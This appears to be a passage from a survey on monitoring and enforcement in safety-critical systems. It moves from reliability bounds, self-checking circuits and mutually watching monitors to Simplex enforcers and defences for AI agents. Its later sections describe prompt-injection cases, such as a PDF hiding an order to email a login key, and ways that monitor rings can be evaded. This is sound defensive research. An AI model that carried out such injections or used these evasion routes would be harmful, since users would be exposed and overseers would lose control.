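The bound covers only demands that both systems miss. A monitor can also raise a false alarm, and the main system cannot overrule it. The rate of false alarms from the monitor is at most

*f* × *q*′

where *f* is the rate at which an imperfect monitor would raise them and *q*′ is the probability that it is imperfect in this respect. The main system's reliability does not appear in this formula.

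Suppose an aircraft system behaves dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its monitor would miss some of these cases. Undetected failures then occur at most once in 100 million hours, leaving aside faults in shared parts such as sensors. If *q*′, the chance that the monitor can raise false alarms, is also 1 in 1,000, and such a monitor would raise one every 1,000 hours, then false alarms occur at most once in a million hours. That limit is 100 times as high as the one for undetected failures. It is acceptable if an alarm only makes the pilots consult a checklist, but if an alarm switches something off automatically, designers need much stronger evidence about false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby therefore multiply each rate by the loss from that kind of mistake and add the results to compare the monitor's benefits with the risk it introduces.

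In 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were struggling to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor reset part of the electronics and their main instrument displays went blank. The monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as its designers had specified, so estimating its probability of perfection against that specification would not have revealed the danger.

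Precautions against false alarms can also disable a useful monitor. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device could detect the low fuel level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers did this to prevent false alarms. The two researchers would have preferred a monitor that checked how fuel was distributed among the tanks, because it could have given a reliable warning much earlier.

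### Later corrections to the bound

Bev Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo (2013) found a way to combine estimates without assuming anything about how they are linked. Their rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose assessors are 95% confident that *p* is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that *q* is below 1 in 10,000. The product can exceed 1 in 100 million only if at least one claim is wrong. The chance of that is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, so the assessors can be at least 85% confident that the product is no higher than 1 in 100 million.

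Another problem is that tests without failures are weak evidence of perfection, because a monitor that fails once in a billion demands would pass them too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, therefore replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection". A quasi-perfect monitor fails on no more than a tiny fraction *ε* of demands. If *q* now stands for the probability that the monitor is not quasi-perfect, the bound is

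*ε* × (1 − *q*) + *p* × *q*

If the monitor is quasi-perfect, both systems fail together on at most a fraction *ε* of demands. If it isn't, the calculation again assumes that the monitor never helps.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of *ε*. If *ε* is 1 in 10,000, a reactor that faces two demands a year for 50 years has about a 99% chance that its monitor never fails. But with *p* at 1 in 1,000 and *q* at 1 in 100, the bound is then about 11 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 for a possibly perfect monitor. Lowering *ε* to 1 in a million reduces the bound to about 1.1 in 100,000.

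Testing can now increase confidence that the monitor is quasi-perfect. In one of Zhao and colleagues' illustrations, assessors start out fairly confident that at least 90% of monitors developed in the same way would be perfect. After 100,000 demands without a failure, the upper limit on the probability that the monitor is imperfect is 2.8%, and it is still 2.8% after ten million. Over the same range, the upper limit on the probability that it is not quasi-perfect falls from 2.5% to about 0.0001%. But few projects could run ten million realistic tests, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are modest for realistic numbers.

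Leftover doubts also limit what assessors can claim when they need an average failure probability instead of a confidence level. Zhao and colleagues consider assessors who are 95% confident that *p* is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that *q* is below 1 in 100. The bound on the average is then about 5%, because the assessors have not ruled out that both systems are useless in the remaining cases. If they are also certain that *p* is below 1 in 1,000 and *q* below 1 in 10, the bound drops about ten-thousandfold, to about 5 in a million, but they would need good reasons for that certainty.

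### Why the monitor should be simple

The only property of the monitor that affects the original bound is its chance of being perfect. A sophisticated monitor might catch 99.99% of the main system's failures, but if it almost certainly has a bug somewhere, *q* is close to 1 and the bound is hardly better than *p* alone. A much simpler monitor with a 99% chance of being perfect lowers the bound to *p*/100. The sophisticated monitor may well be safer in practice, but its designers cannot use this bound to show that.

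Ordinary programming does not bring *q* nearly low enough. Six of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs ran a million tests without failing. Even if all six were perfect, *q* for such programs would be about 78%, which lowers the bound by less than a quarter. To get *q* down to 1% or less, designers need something small enough for people to examine completely, as Anderson required of a reference monitor. Aviation guidelines already reflect this idea by letting designers meet the highest level of assurance with a main system developed to a middle level and a monitor developed to the highest.

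Simplicity can also make a check less accurate. The roll-rate check on the A300 was about as simple as a check can be, but it was a poor test of whether the electronics had failed. Designers need a condition that is both easy to check and closely tied to the danger, and some systems may not have one. Littlewood and Rushby thought the A300's designers should have changed the electronics instead of monitoring them.

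### Where a probability of perfection could come from

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that assessors could estimate *q* from a formal proof, a review of the specification and extensive testing without failures. They consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. A single failure during the final evaluation would invalidate the claim, and the developers would have to replace the monitor rather than repair it.

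A proof alone does not give a figure for a system's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini warned that it is hard to say how likely a proof is to be wrong, and that a proof applies to a formal description, which may not match the real product. The verified seL4 kernel, for example, had a cache fault that its proofs did not cover.

Assessors could also look at the developers' record. If a method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will succeed again at

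(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

By this formula, a *q* of 1 in 100 requires 98 earlier monitors, all perfect, and a *q* of 1 in 10,000 requires 9,998. A developer is unlikely to have built that many similar monitors, or to know that every one was perfect. Littlewood and Rushby are more hopeful because highly assured aircraft software has an excellent record over many hours of flight. But software with faults that cause failures extremely rarely could have the same record, which is why Zhao and colleagues turned to quasi-perfection.

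A reviewer of Zhao and colleagues' paper doubted that assessors who might face legal consequences would be any more willing to state a few probabilities than to describe their beliefs in full. Zhao and colleagues replied that their method at least makes the task easier, and that an assessor who cannot justify even a few numbers should decline to make a claim. The reply is sensible, but it means the mathematics may be sound yet unusable for a particular system. The bound is most convincing as a way to show what a safety claim depends on, since critics can challenge *p*, *q* and *C* separately.

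### Demands chosen by an attacker

The value of *p* holds only for demands that arise at random in normal operation. If the main system fails on one demand in a million and an attacker can find and submit that demand, the system's failure probability is effectively 1. The fake proof that fooled two of Lean's proof checkers was a demand of this kind.

Protection then depends only on whether the monitor is perfect. A monitor that is perfect for every possible input stops the attack, so the probability that a successful input exists is at most *q*, plus *C* for faults common to both systems. In the example with *p* at 1 in 1,000 and *q* at 1 in 100, the bound rises from about 2 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. A quasi-perfect monitor does not offer comparable protection, because the attacker can look for the few demands on which it fails. The bound also assumes that the attacker can only submit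 inputs, so it does not apply to someone who can alter the monitor or its sensors.

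## Monitors that check themselves or each other

The reliability bounds for monitored systems assume that nothing checks the monitor while it runs. Some designers have tried to avoid relying on an unchecked component by building monitors that expose their own faults, or by arranging several monitors so that each watches another.

### A checker with two output wires

A machine can detect faults by doing each calculation on two separate circuits and comparing the results. A simple comparator has one output wire, which carries 0 if the results match and 1 if they don't. If a fault leaves that wire stuck at 0, nobody will notice that the comparator can no longer raise an alarm.

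In 1968, two IBM researchers, Carter and Schneider, described checkers with two output wires that carry opposite values (0 1 or 1 0) when all is well and matching values (0 0 or 1 1) when something is wrong. A wire stuck at one value will therefore sooner or later match the other and signal an error.

The smallest useful example compares two results of two bits each. The first circuit outputs *x*₁ and *x*₂. The second does the same calculation but outputs the opposite of each bit, *y*₁ and *y*₂. The checker computes

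*z*₁ = (*x*₁ AND *x*₂) OR (*y*₁ AND *y*₂)

*z*₂ = (*x*₁ AND *y*₂) OR (*y*₁ AND *x*₂)

| Situation | *x*₁ *x*₂ | *y*₁ *y*₂ | *z*₁ *z*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0 0 | 1 1 | 1 0 |
| No fault | 0 1 | 1 0 | 0 1 |
| No fault | 1 0 | 0 1 | 0 1 |
| No fault | 1 1 | 0 0 | 1 0 |
| First circuit outputs 1 0 instead of 0 0 | 1 0 | 1 1 | 1 1 (alarm) |
| Checker's *z*₁ wire is stuck at 0 | 0 0 | 1 1 | 0 0 (alarm) |

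If *z*₁ is stuck at 0, the results 0 1 and 1 0 still produce a normal output, but 0 0 or 1 1 sets off the alarm. Some faults take longer to appear. If the part that computes *x*₁ AND *x*₂ is stuck at 0, only the result 1 1 exposes it. Together, the four fault-free inputs expose every fault in which a single wire in the checker is stuck at 0 or 1.

The design assumes that only one wire sticks at a time, and that all four inputs occur before a second one sticks. If *z*₁ sticks at 1 and *z*₂ then sticks at 0 before the first fault is detected, the output stays at 1 0, which indicates no fault. The checker also can't detect a design mistake that makes both circuits produce the same wrong answer. Some other device has to read the two wires and stop the machine, and if that device fails, the alarm has no effect.

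### The Byzantine generals

When two circuits disagree, the machine cannot determine which one is right. With three replicas, a voter can take the majority result and the machine can keep running. But the healthy replicas will agree only if they start from the same data, and a faulty sensor computer might send a different reading to each of them. The replicas could compare what they received, but a faulty replica might then pass on a false value.

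Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease presented this problem in 1982 as a story about Byzantine generals. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who can also exchange messages. Some of them, including the commander, may be traitors, who can send anything to anyone. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order he sent.

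Three officers cannot guarantee this if one is a traitor. Suppose lieutenant A receives the order "attack", but lieutenant B claims to have received "retreat". If B is the traitor, the commander is loyal and A has to attack. If the commander is the traitor and sent two different orders, A sees the same messages and so still attacks. But B, who received "retreat" and hears that A received "attack", retreats by the same reasoning, so the two loyal lieutenants follow different orders.

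A fourth officer solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander's order was, then follows the majority of the three versions. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant hears the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, and those two versions outvote the traitor's. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they all have the same three versions and make the same choice.

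In general, without signatures, it takes at least 3*f* + 1 participants to tolerate *f* traitors, so two traitors require seven. With signatures that nobody can forge, three officers are enough to tolerate one traitor. A treacherous lieutenant can no longer misquote the commander, and if a treacherous commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can show them to each other and fall back on an agreed default.

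### What checks the voter and the network

A single voter could undo the benefit of three replicas, because if it fails, the system fails. Designers can give each replica its own voter, so that a broken voter does no more harm than a broken replica. This works until the results have to control something physical, such as a valve. Designers can move the vote into the machinery, for example by having three motors push on one shaft so that two can overpower the third, but the shaft itself has no replica.

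The Byzantine result also depends on the network. Lamport, Shostak and Pease assumed that messages arrive unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent each one, and that the receiver can tell when a message is missing. A separate cable between each pair of computers nearly meets these assumptions, and four computers need six cables. If all the messages pass through one switch instead, a faulty switch can alter any of them and make several computers appear faulty at once. Signatures would expose the alterations, but if the switch stopped working, the computers still couldn't communicate.

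The number *f* is an assumption too. If two of four computers are faulty, the other two may accept a false result without any sign of trouble, and no component can determine how many are faulty. Engineers have to justify their choice of *f* beforehand, with evidence about how often the computers fail and whether they fail together.

### A reliable computing base

Replication inside an operating system raises the same question about the software that manages the replicas. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Döbel and Härtig, 2012) presents a system designed to survive brief processor faults, such as a cosmic ray changing a bit in a register. It runs two or three copies of a program, each on its own processor core and in its own area of memory, without changing the program or needing its source code.

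The copies run independently until one asks the operating system to do something, such as read a file. That copy waits for the others to make the same request. A master process compares their states, has the request carried out once, and gives every copy the result. A corrupted copy is therefore caught before its error can affect anything outside it. Device drivers and network software run as ordinary programs in this system, so the master can replicate most of them too.

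Replication cannot protect the master, or the kernel and basic services it runs on, because replication depends on all of them working correctly. Döbel and Härtig call this software the reliable computing base, by analogy with the trusted computing base in security. They propose running it on a few processor cores built to resist hardware faults, while the replicas run on many cheap, ordinary cores.

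They did not build the resilient cores because, they said, as operating system researchers they lacked the expertise to design them. They expected manufacturers to offer such chips soon, since phone processors already combined different kinds of core. They measured the overhead of communication between the two groups of cores on an ordinary 12-core machine. The fastest method, in which the master and the replicas repeatedly checked an agreed location in memory, was even faster than handling each request on the replica's own core. The experiment shows that the overhead of the split is acceptable, but it does not test whether the reliable computing base would survive a fault.

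Döbel and Härtig also looked for weak points where the two groups of cores interact. If a faulty core never makes its request, the master could wait forever, so the system needs a watchdog. If a fault corrupts a replica's state on its way to the master, the master detects the error when it compares the replicas. A faulty core that writes to the wrong place in memory is the hardest case, because it could overwrite the master's data. To prevent this, every cheap core needs working memory-protection hardware that only the resilient cores can configure. The design also relies on error-correcting memory.

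Replication therefore shrinks the final layer considerably, since applications, drivers and network software no longer belong to it. The layer now consists of the kernel, some basic services, the master, the resilient cores, and a few pieces of hardware on the cores that were supposed to need no trust. Replication doesn't catch programming mistakes, because identical copies will make the same mistake and pass the comparison, so the replicas can rely only on the remaining software for protection against them.

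### The metacognitive loop

AI researchers have mostly added a single monitoring level and left that level unmonitored. One example is the Meta-Cognitive Loop, which repairs a host system when its expectations fail. Michael Anderson (not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 Air Force study) and Perlis explained the reasoning behind it in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005). They wanted to cure brittleness, the tendency of AI systems to fail completely when conditions differ slightly from what their designers planned for. One driverless car in a desert race kept trying to drive through a fence it couldn't detect. If its software had compared its progress with the progress it should have been making, it could at least have detected that something was wrong.

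The loop has three stages, called note, assess and guide. Anderson and Perlis illustrate them with someone waiting for a friend at a restaurant:

1. **Note.** The system stores the expectation that the friend will be there at noon. At noon it adds "the friend is here" to its beliefs. Its senses have supplied "the friend is not here", and a rule that looks for direct contradictions finds the pair.
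2. **Assess.** The system compares the contradiction with a list of known types of problem and classifies it as a missed appointment.
3. **Guide.** The system picks a response from the list for that type, such as phoning the friend, and checks whether it works. If the problem fits no known type, the system can ask for help, experiment, postpone the task or give up.

Anderson and Perlis report that even a crude version of the loop helped in the experiment with changing rewards on a grid. This version made the program relearn everything whenever its expectations had failed three times, and it beat ordinary learning programs when the change in rewards was large. A more refined version chose between ignoring the problem, making a small adjustment and relearning everything. It did best overall, but less well after medium-sized changes.

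Nothing monitors the module that runs the loop. Almost everything else in the system can adapt under the loop's direction, but this module is fixed, and Anderson and Perlis say it must be simple and fast so that it doesn't get bogged down in its own work. They called the idea of training this module as well "intriguing" but did not pursue it. The loop has one check on itself, a limit on how long a repair can go without progress. Exceeding the limit counts as a new problem and forces the system to drop the repair, postpone it or seek help. This resembles a watchdog timer, except that the limit has no effect unless the module is working.

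As with a watchdog, the argument for leaving the loop unwatched is that it is simple enough to examine. That argument is weaker here because the lists of problems and responses can change as the system learns. Designers can examine the fixed module before the system starts, but not the entries it will use a year later.

Krause, Schermerhorn and Scheutz, in *Crossing Boundaries*, noted that work on the loop had not addressed how to distribute it through a system. They built self-monitoring into three levels of a robot: its individual components, the software connecting them, and its goal manager. In one test, the robot had to find a laboratory by the sign on its door. It stopped at the wrong door when it used a fast colour detector, and drove past the right one when it used a slower, more accurate detector. When the vision component could monitor itself, it used the fast detector to find a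 candidate, then requested a pause and checked the sign with the accurate one, which rejected both wrong doors. The second check was useful because the detectors made different mistakes. The fast one rarely missed the right sign but often picked out others of the same colour.

### Components that learn to monitor each other

Kennedy and Sloman (2003), in *Autonomous Recovery from Hostile Code Insertion using Distributed Reflection*, tried to avoid leaving the top monitor unmonitored by having the monitors watch each other. "Reflection" here means a system's observation of its own operation. In their design, each monitor, or meta-level, is also observed and repaired by another meta-level.

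They tested this in a simple virtual world called Treasure, where a vehicle collects treasure, avoids ditches and recharges its energy supply. The treasure gradually loses value, and the system "dies" if the total value falls too low. The software consists of if-then rules grouped into modules for seeing, reasoning, acting and monitoring. Each monitor can read a record of which rules have recently fired.

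The monitors are not given a description of normal behaviour. They learn it, in a process that Kennedy (2008), in *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation*, divides into three phases for a system with two monitors:

1. In a protected environment, both monitors learn which patterns of rules fire when the vehicle's main software is working normally.
2. The experimenters allow attacks on the main software only. The monitors take turns. While one detects and repairs the damage, the other records which rules it uses, and so learns what a healthy monitor does.
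3. The experimenters lift the restrictions, and attacks can hit the monitors too.

The second phase is necessary because a monitor does its most important work only when something goes wrong. Without examples of that work, the other monitor might classify a proper repair as an attack. The method assumes that a monitor behaves much the same when repairing another monitor as when repairing the main software. Kennedy uses the same rules for both jobs to make this more likely.

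A monitor makes a repair only when the pattern of rules is unfamiliar and the vehicle's situation gets worse unexpectedly. Suppose an attacker alters the vision module so that the vehicle no longer detects ditches. The usual rules stop firing near a ditch, and the vehicle gets into trouble. A monitor then identifies the vision module as faulty and replaces it with a backup copy. If the attacker has also disabled that monitor, the other one can restore it in the same way. Requiring both signs should prevent many false alarms, but an attack that causes no visible harm at first may then go undetected.

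The experimenters injected such faults artificially, including faults in the detection and repair modules. Kennedy and Sloman report that the system could recover from certain kinds of hostile code even when some of its self-monitoring components were disabled. This shows that mutual repair is possible, but it provides little evidence of how well the method would resist a determined attacker, because the world was simple and the experimenters chose the attacks.

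The system also relied on two conditions that the monitors did not check. The backup copies had to be uncorrupted, since a monitor that installed a corrupted backup would spread the damage. The first phase had to be free of attacks, because the monitors would have learned to treat any hostile code already present as part of normal behaviour.

### When monitors disagree

Monitors that can modify each other can also damage each other. Kennedy describes a case where one monitor reports an error in the main software and a second monitor reports that the first is mistaken. Since the monitors check each other, the first may at the same time report a fault in the second. With only two monitors, each report is as credible as the other. If both monitors act, each may "repair" a healthy partner, or they may undo each other's work indefinitely.

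Kennedy's first remedy is to let the first monitor to reach a decision announce it and block the others until its action has had some effect. This can stop uncompromised monitors from interfering with each other. It is dangerous if one of them contains hostile code, because that monitor can block the others by deciding first, and Kennedy acknowledges that such code could cause rapid damage.

Kennedy suggests a majority vote for that situation. An earlier implementation had three monitors, each watching the other two. The monitors had to learn to recognise voting as part of a healthy monitor's behaviour, which complicated training. The method worked in a restricted artificial environment, but Kennedy calls applying it to large, real systems a significant challenge.

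The Byzantine result requires four participants to tolerate one traitor, because a traitor can send different messages to different participants. Kennedy has only three voting monitors, but they can read each other's activity directly. If they all read the same accurate record, a hostile monitor has much less scope to mislead the others in this way. The monitors then depend on whatever produces the record.

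### A ring of monitors with a hidden gap

*Self-monitoring Monitors* (Stolfo, Greenbaum and Sethumadhavan, 2009) applies mutual monitoring to ordinary computers, where an intruder or a dishonest administrator may switch off the antivirus software before doing anything else. Each monitor in a ring regularly checks that the next one is still running and raises an alarm if it has stopped.

A complete ring would raise an alarm even when an authorised person shut it down, for example to install an update. One monitor therefore ignores its neighbour. An authorised person stops that neighbour first, then the monitor that the neighbour was watching, and so on around the ring. The order is random and changes each time the computer starts. An attacker who has to guess the full order of *n* monitors has a 1 in *n*! chance of being right, which is about 1 in 3.6 million for ten monitors.

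Stolfo and colleagues then considered stronger attackers. An attacker who can see which monitors exchange messages can work out the ring and only has to guess the starting point, so the chance of success rises to 1 in 10. Stolfo and colleagues hide the ring by having every monitor send messages to all the others but react only to those from one. An attacker who can stop all the monitors on a computer at once can still defeat this, because none is left to raise the alarm. They therefore add monitors on other computers to detect when the first computer goes silent.

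The design still needs a secure start-up process, for which Stolfo and colleagues suggest a TPM chip. It does not cover attacks that read or alter the monitors' memory, for which they suggest special hardware. The ring mainly tests whether each program is running, so an attacker may be able to keep the expected signals going while disabling the program's real work, as with a watchdog timer. Stolfo and colleagues raise this problem about monitors that simply broadcast that they are active.

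### Whether a circle ends the regress

A circle of monitors gives every component a monitor. But if an attacker controls every member, each can report that its neighbour is healthy, just as it would in a sound circle, so people cannot tell from the reports alone whether the circle is sound. Kennedy and Sloman's protected training phase and Stolfo's secure start-up give people a reason to believe that the circle began in a sound state, and both come from outside the circle.

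After that, safety depends on how many members go bad before the others repair them. Attackers may move from machine to machine and eventually visit every one, even if they never control many at once. *How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, by Ostrovsky and Yung, studies networks of machines that protect each other against viruses that spread this way. Ostrovsky and Yung state that this protection is impossible unless every machine can erase parts of its own memory. The other machines can send help, but they cannot give this ability to a machine that lacks it.

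Adding monitors to a circle can't reduce the risk of a failure that affects all of them at once. Suppose each monitor has an independent 1% chance of failing, the circle fails when a majority of its monitors do, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in their shared code that disables them all. The circle's chance of failing is then at least 1 in 1,000, however many monitors it has.

| Number of monitors | Chance that a majority fail independently | Total chance of failure |
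|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 3 in 10,000 | About 13 in 10,000 |
| 5 | About 0.1 in 10,000 | About 10 in 10,000 |

Two extra monitors make independent failures about 30 times less likely but reduce the total risk by less than a quarter. They don't help against an attacker who has found the shared flaw. Using different code for each monitor reduces the problem, but separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and AI models that judge one another may share faults too.

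Kennedy argues that monitors should be diverse, because a second monitor that uses the same knowledge and methods as the first has no grounds for questioning it. For example, one might track which rules fire while the other tracks how the contents of memory change. But she also wants monitors to reuse the same mechanisms so that they can learn to recognise each other's normal behaviour. These aims conflict, because monitors with more in common are easier to train but more likely to fail together.

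Monitors can also share a platform, even if their code differs. All of Kennedy and Sloman's monitors ran in one simulation toolkit, which executed their rules, so an attacker who altered the toolkit could have given every monitor a false record. The Linux kernel has a similar problem, which Proskurin (2025) of BlueRock Security calls the kernel self-protection paradox. Modules loaded into the kernel run with the same privileges as the kernel itself, so a malicious module can attack the kernel's own protection code. Proskurin proposes using the processor's virtualisation features, which let a hypervisor enforce protection from a more privileged level. The monitors in a circle could likewise run in separate partitions, but they would then all depend on the kernel or hypervisor that keeps the partitions apart.

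## Simple enforcers around learned controllers and AI agents

Monitors that watch each other still depend on something outside the group, such as the kernel that isolates them. Designers of a system that uses an AI model can accept this dependence from the start by leaving the model untrusted and putting a small conventional program, an enforcer, between it and the world. The model can propose any action, but the action takes effect only if the enforcer allows it. The enforcer is then the final layer, and people can examine it as they would any other small program. Control engineers used this approach long before language models existed.

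### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation committee Sha chaired, calls it a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

For example, a new sorting program may be fast but too complicated to verify. The system runs it under a time limit, and a small checker then checks whether the result is in order and contains the same items as the original list. If the check fails, the system sorts the list again with a slow program that has been proved correct. The final list is right as long as the fast program cannot tamper with the checker or the slow program.

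A moving machine cannot throw away a bad result afterwards, because the result may be a crash. Its enforcer has to act earlier. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes three components:

- A high-performance controller runs the machine in normal operation. It can be a neural network.
- A high-assurance controller stabilises the machine and keeps it safe, possibly at the cost of performance.
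- A decision module watches the machine's state and the proposed actions. It hands control to the high-assurance controller if those actions could lead to danger.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup needs only a simple, verified way to keep the machine safe or make it safe again. It does not have to do the complex controller's job. A self-driving car needs maps, cameras and traffic rules to reach an address, but on an empty test track it may need only its brakes to avoid a collision.

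### A car approaching a wall

The decision module must switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. They count a state as safe only if the machine can stay within its safety limits from then on.

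Suppose a car's brakes reduce its speed by *b* = 5 metres per second every second. From a speed *v*, the car needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop, so at a distance *d* from the wall it is safe only if

*v*² ≤ 2*bd*

At 40 metres, the highest safe speed is √(2 × 5 × 40) = 20 metres per second.

The module must act before the car reaches this limit, because it checks only at intervals. Suppose it checks ten times a second, and the engine can add at most 3 metres per second every second. At each check, the module calculates whether the brakes could still stop the car if the complex controller accelerated as hard as it could until the next check. The table follows a faulty controller that accelerates this hard all the way.

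| Time | Distance to wall | Speed | Worst-case distance left at next check | Braking distance needed then | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 40.0 m | 18.0 m/s | 38.2 m | 33.5 m | Continue |
| 0.1 s | 38.2 m | 18.3 m/s | 36.3 m | 34.6 m | Continue |
| 0.2 s | 36.3 m | 18.6 m/s | 34.5 m | 35.7 m | Brake |

The car stops about 1.7 metres from the wall. If the module had waited for one more check, the car would have hit the wall at about 3.5 metres per second.

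The calculation doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so it holds for a neural network, a human driver or a saboteur, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they retrain the network. But it depends on the figures for the car. On a wet road, where the brakes might manage only 4 metres per second every second, the same decision would come too late and the car would hit the wall at about 7 metres per second. The calculation depends just as much on the distance measurement. If a neural network estimates distance from camera images, that network belongs to the trusted computing base (TCB), even if the network that drives the car does not.

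Most machines are too complicated for such a short formula. An enforcer can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and check that it ends safely. A car may end at a standstill, and an aeroplane may end in a circle that it can keep flying. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these predictions can become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

### From human pilots to neural networks

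Hobbs and colleagues also describe a rescue in May 2016 in which the complex controller was a person. A student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

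Researchers have since used neural networks as the untrusted controller. In the classic Simplex design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to return control to the network and to retrain it after it proposes an unsafe action. The paper applies the method to a rover crossing a field of obstacles and to an artificial pancreas controller. Retraining the network during operation would normally undermine earlier evidence of its safety, but here the safety argument doesn't depend on the network.

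*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design that doesn't require the backup controller to be verified in advance. The decision module checks a complete backup plan before each step, and if no new plan passes, the machine follows the last one that did. In one case study, neural networks flew groups of F-16s and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. Both controllers can therefore be untrusted, but the decision module has more to do, because it must correctly predict how every aircraft will move.

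*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes extending Simplex to machines that use large general-purpose AI models to perceive their surroundings and plan. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not report a working system.

### One tool call through a policy check

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, for example to read files or send email. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a document or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) argues that training cannot rule this out, because the model receives the user's request and the document as a single stream of text, and an attacker can imitate any marking in it. The argument shows that training gives no guarantee, but not that attacks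 will often succeed.

Bhattarai and Vu therefore propose a gate based on Anderson's reference monitor, with no language model inside it. Suppose a scientist asks an agent to summarise some papers, and one PDF contains hidden text telling the agent to email the scientist's private login key to a stranger. The attack would go as follows:

1. **Label.** Conventional software labels the PDF "untrusted" because of where it came from. The key already has the label "confidential".
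2. **Propose.** The model falls for the hidden text. It cannot contact the mail server itself, but can only fill in one of a fixed list of actions. It proposes SendEmail, with the stranger's address, the subject "Summary" and the key as the message.
3. **Decide.** A policy checker looks at the action, the user's identity and the labels. The policy forbids emailing confidential content unless a separate Declassify action has released it. No such action has taken place, so the checker returns "deny".
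4. **Execute.** If the answer had been "allow", a trusted adapter would have turned the proposal into a real call to the mail server. Instead, no email goes out, and the log records the denial and the labels that caused it.

Another of their example policies would probably have stopped the attack sooner. It bars the agent from reading anything confidential after an untrusted input until the user confirms it.

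More persuasive hidden text would not change the decision, because the checker relies on the labels and does not interpret the text. But the labels are hard to get right. A model could translate a secret or spell it backwards, so searching the email for the key is not enough. Treating everything the model writes after reading the key as confidential is the safe course, but it would block a lot of harmless work. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge the problem and rely on Declassify to recover some of that work, but somebody has to decide when to allow it.

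Their gate is still a proposal. They set targets for it, including no forbidden actions, fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked, and a drop of less than 10% in task success, but they report no tests against these targets.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has been through such tests. It labels each value separately and divides the work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, traces the basic division to a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison.

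Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes of Tuesday's meeting and send a summary to the project leader named in them. A privileged model receives this request but never the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python to fetch the notes, extract the leader's address, summarise the notes and email the summary. A quarantined model with no access to tools does the extracting and summarising. A conventional interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.

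If an attacker has added "delete all the user's files" to the notes, the agent deletes nothing, because the program contains no such step and the notes cannot add one. But the attacker could change the leader's address, so that the unaltered program sends the summary to the wrong person. To guard against this, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy before each tool call. The policy can forbid sending the summary to anyone who isn't allowed to read the notes.

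*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of office-style tasks and prompt injections, and that task performance was comparable.

### Tasks lost to the restrictions

A later paper, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), found a larger loss of performance. It tested five models on AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates parts of professional tasks to four specialists. Putting CaMeL around each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.

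Much of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write its program before any data arrives. An ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's output by reading it, but with CaMeL, the researchers had to describe every tool's output in advance. They ran CaMeL without security policies, so the losses come from the fixed program alone. A strict policy could block more tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that they adapted for multiple agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The remaining attacks worked because one agent's untrusted data became another's instructions, so protecting each agent separately does not fully protect the group.

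GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt to a model may still succeed, and that such attackers have broken every leading model tested in large-scale trials. For a model as resistant as GPT-5.5, CaMeL's guarantee is a stronger reason to use it than any measured drop in successful attacks.

Checking each action separately can miss harmful combinations. An agent may need permission to read confidential documents and permission to send external email, but using both in one session could leak a document. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes an enforcer that keeps a history of the session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination. When an agent delegates work to another, the enforcer can narrow the permissions passed on but not widen them.

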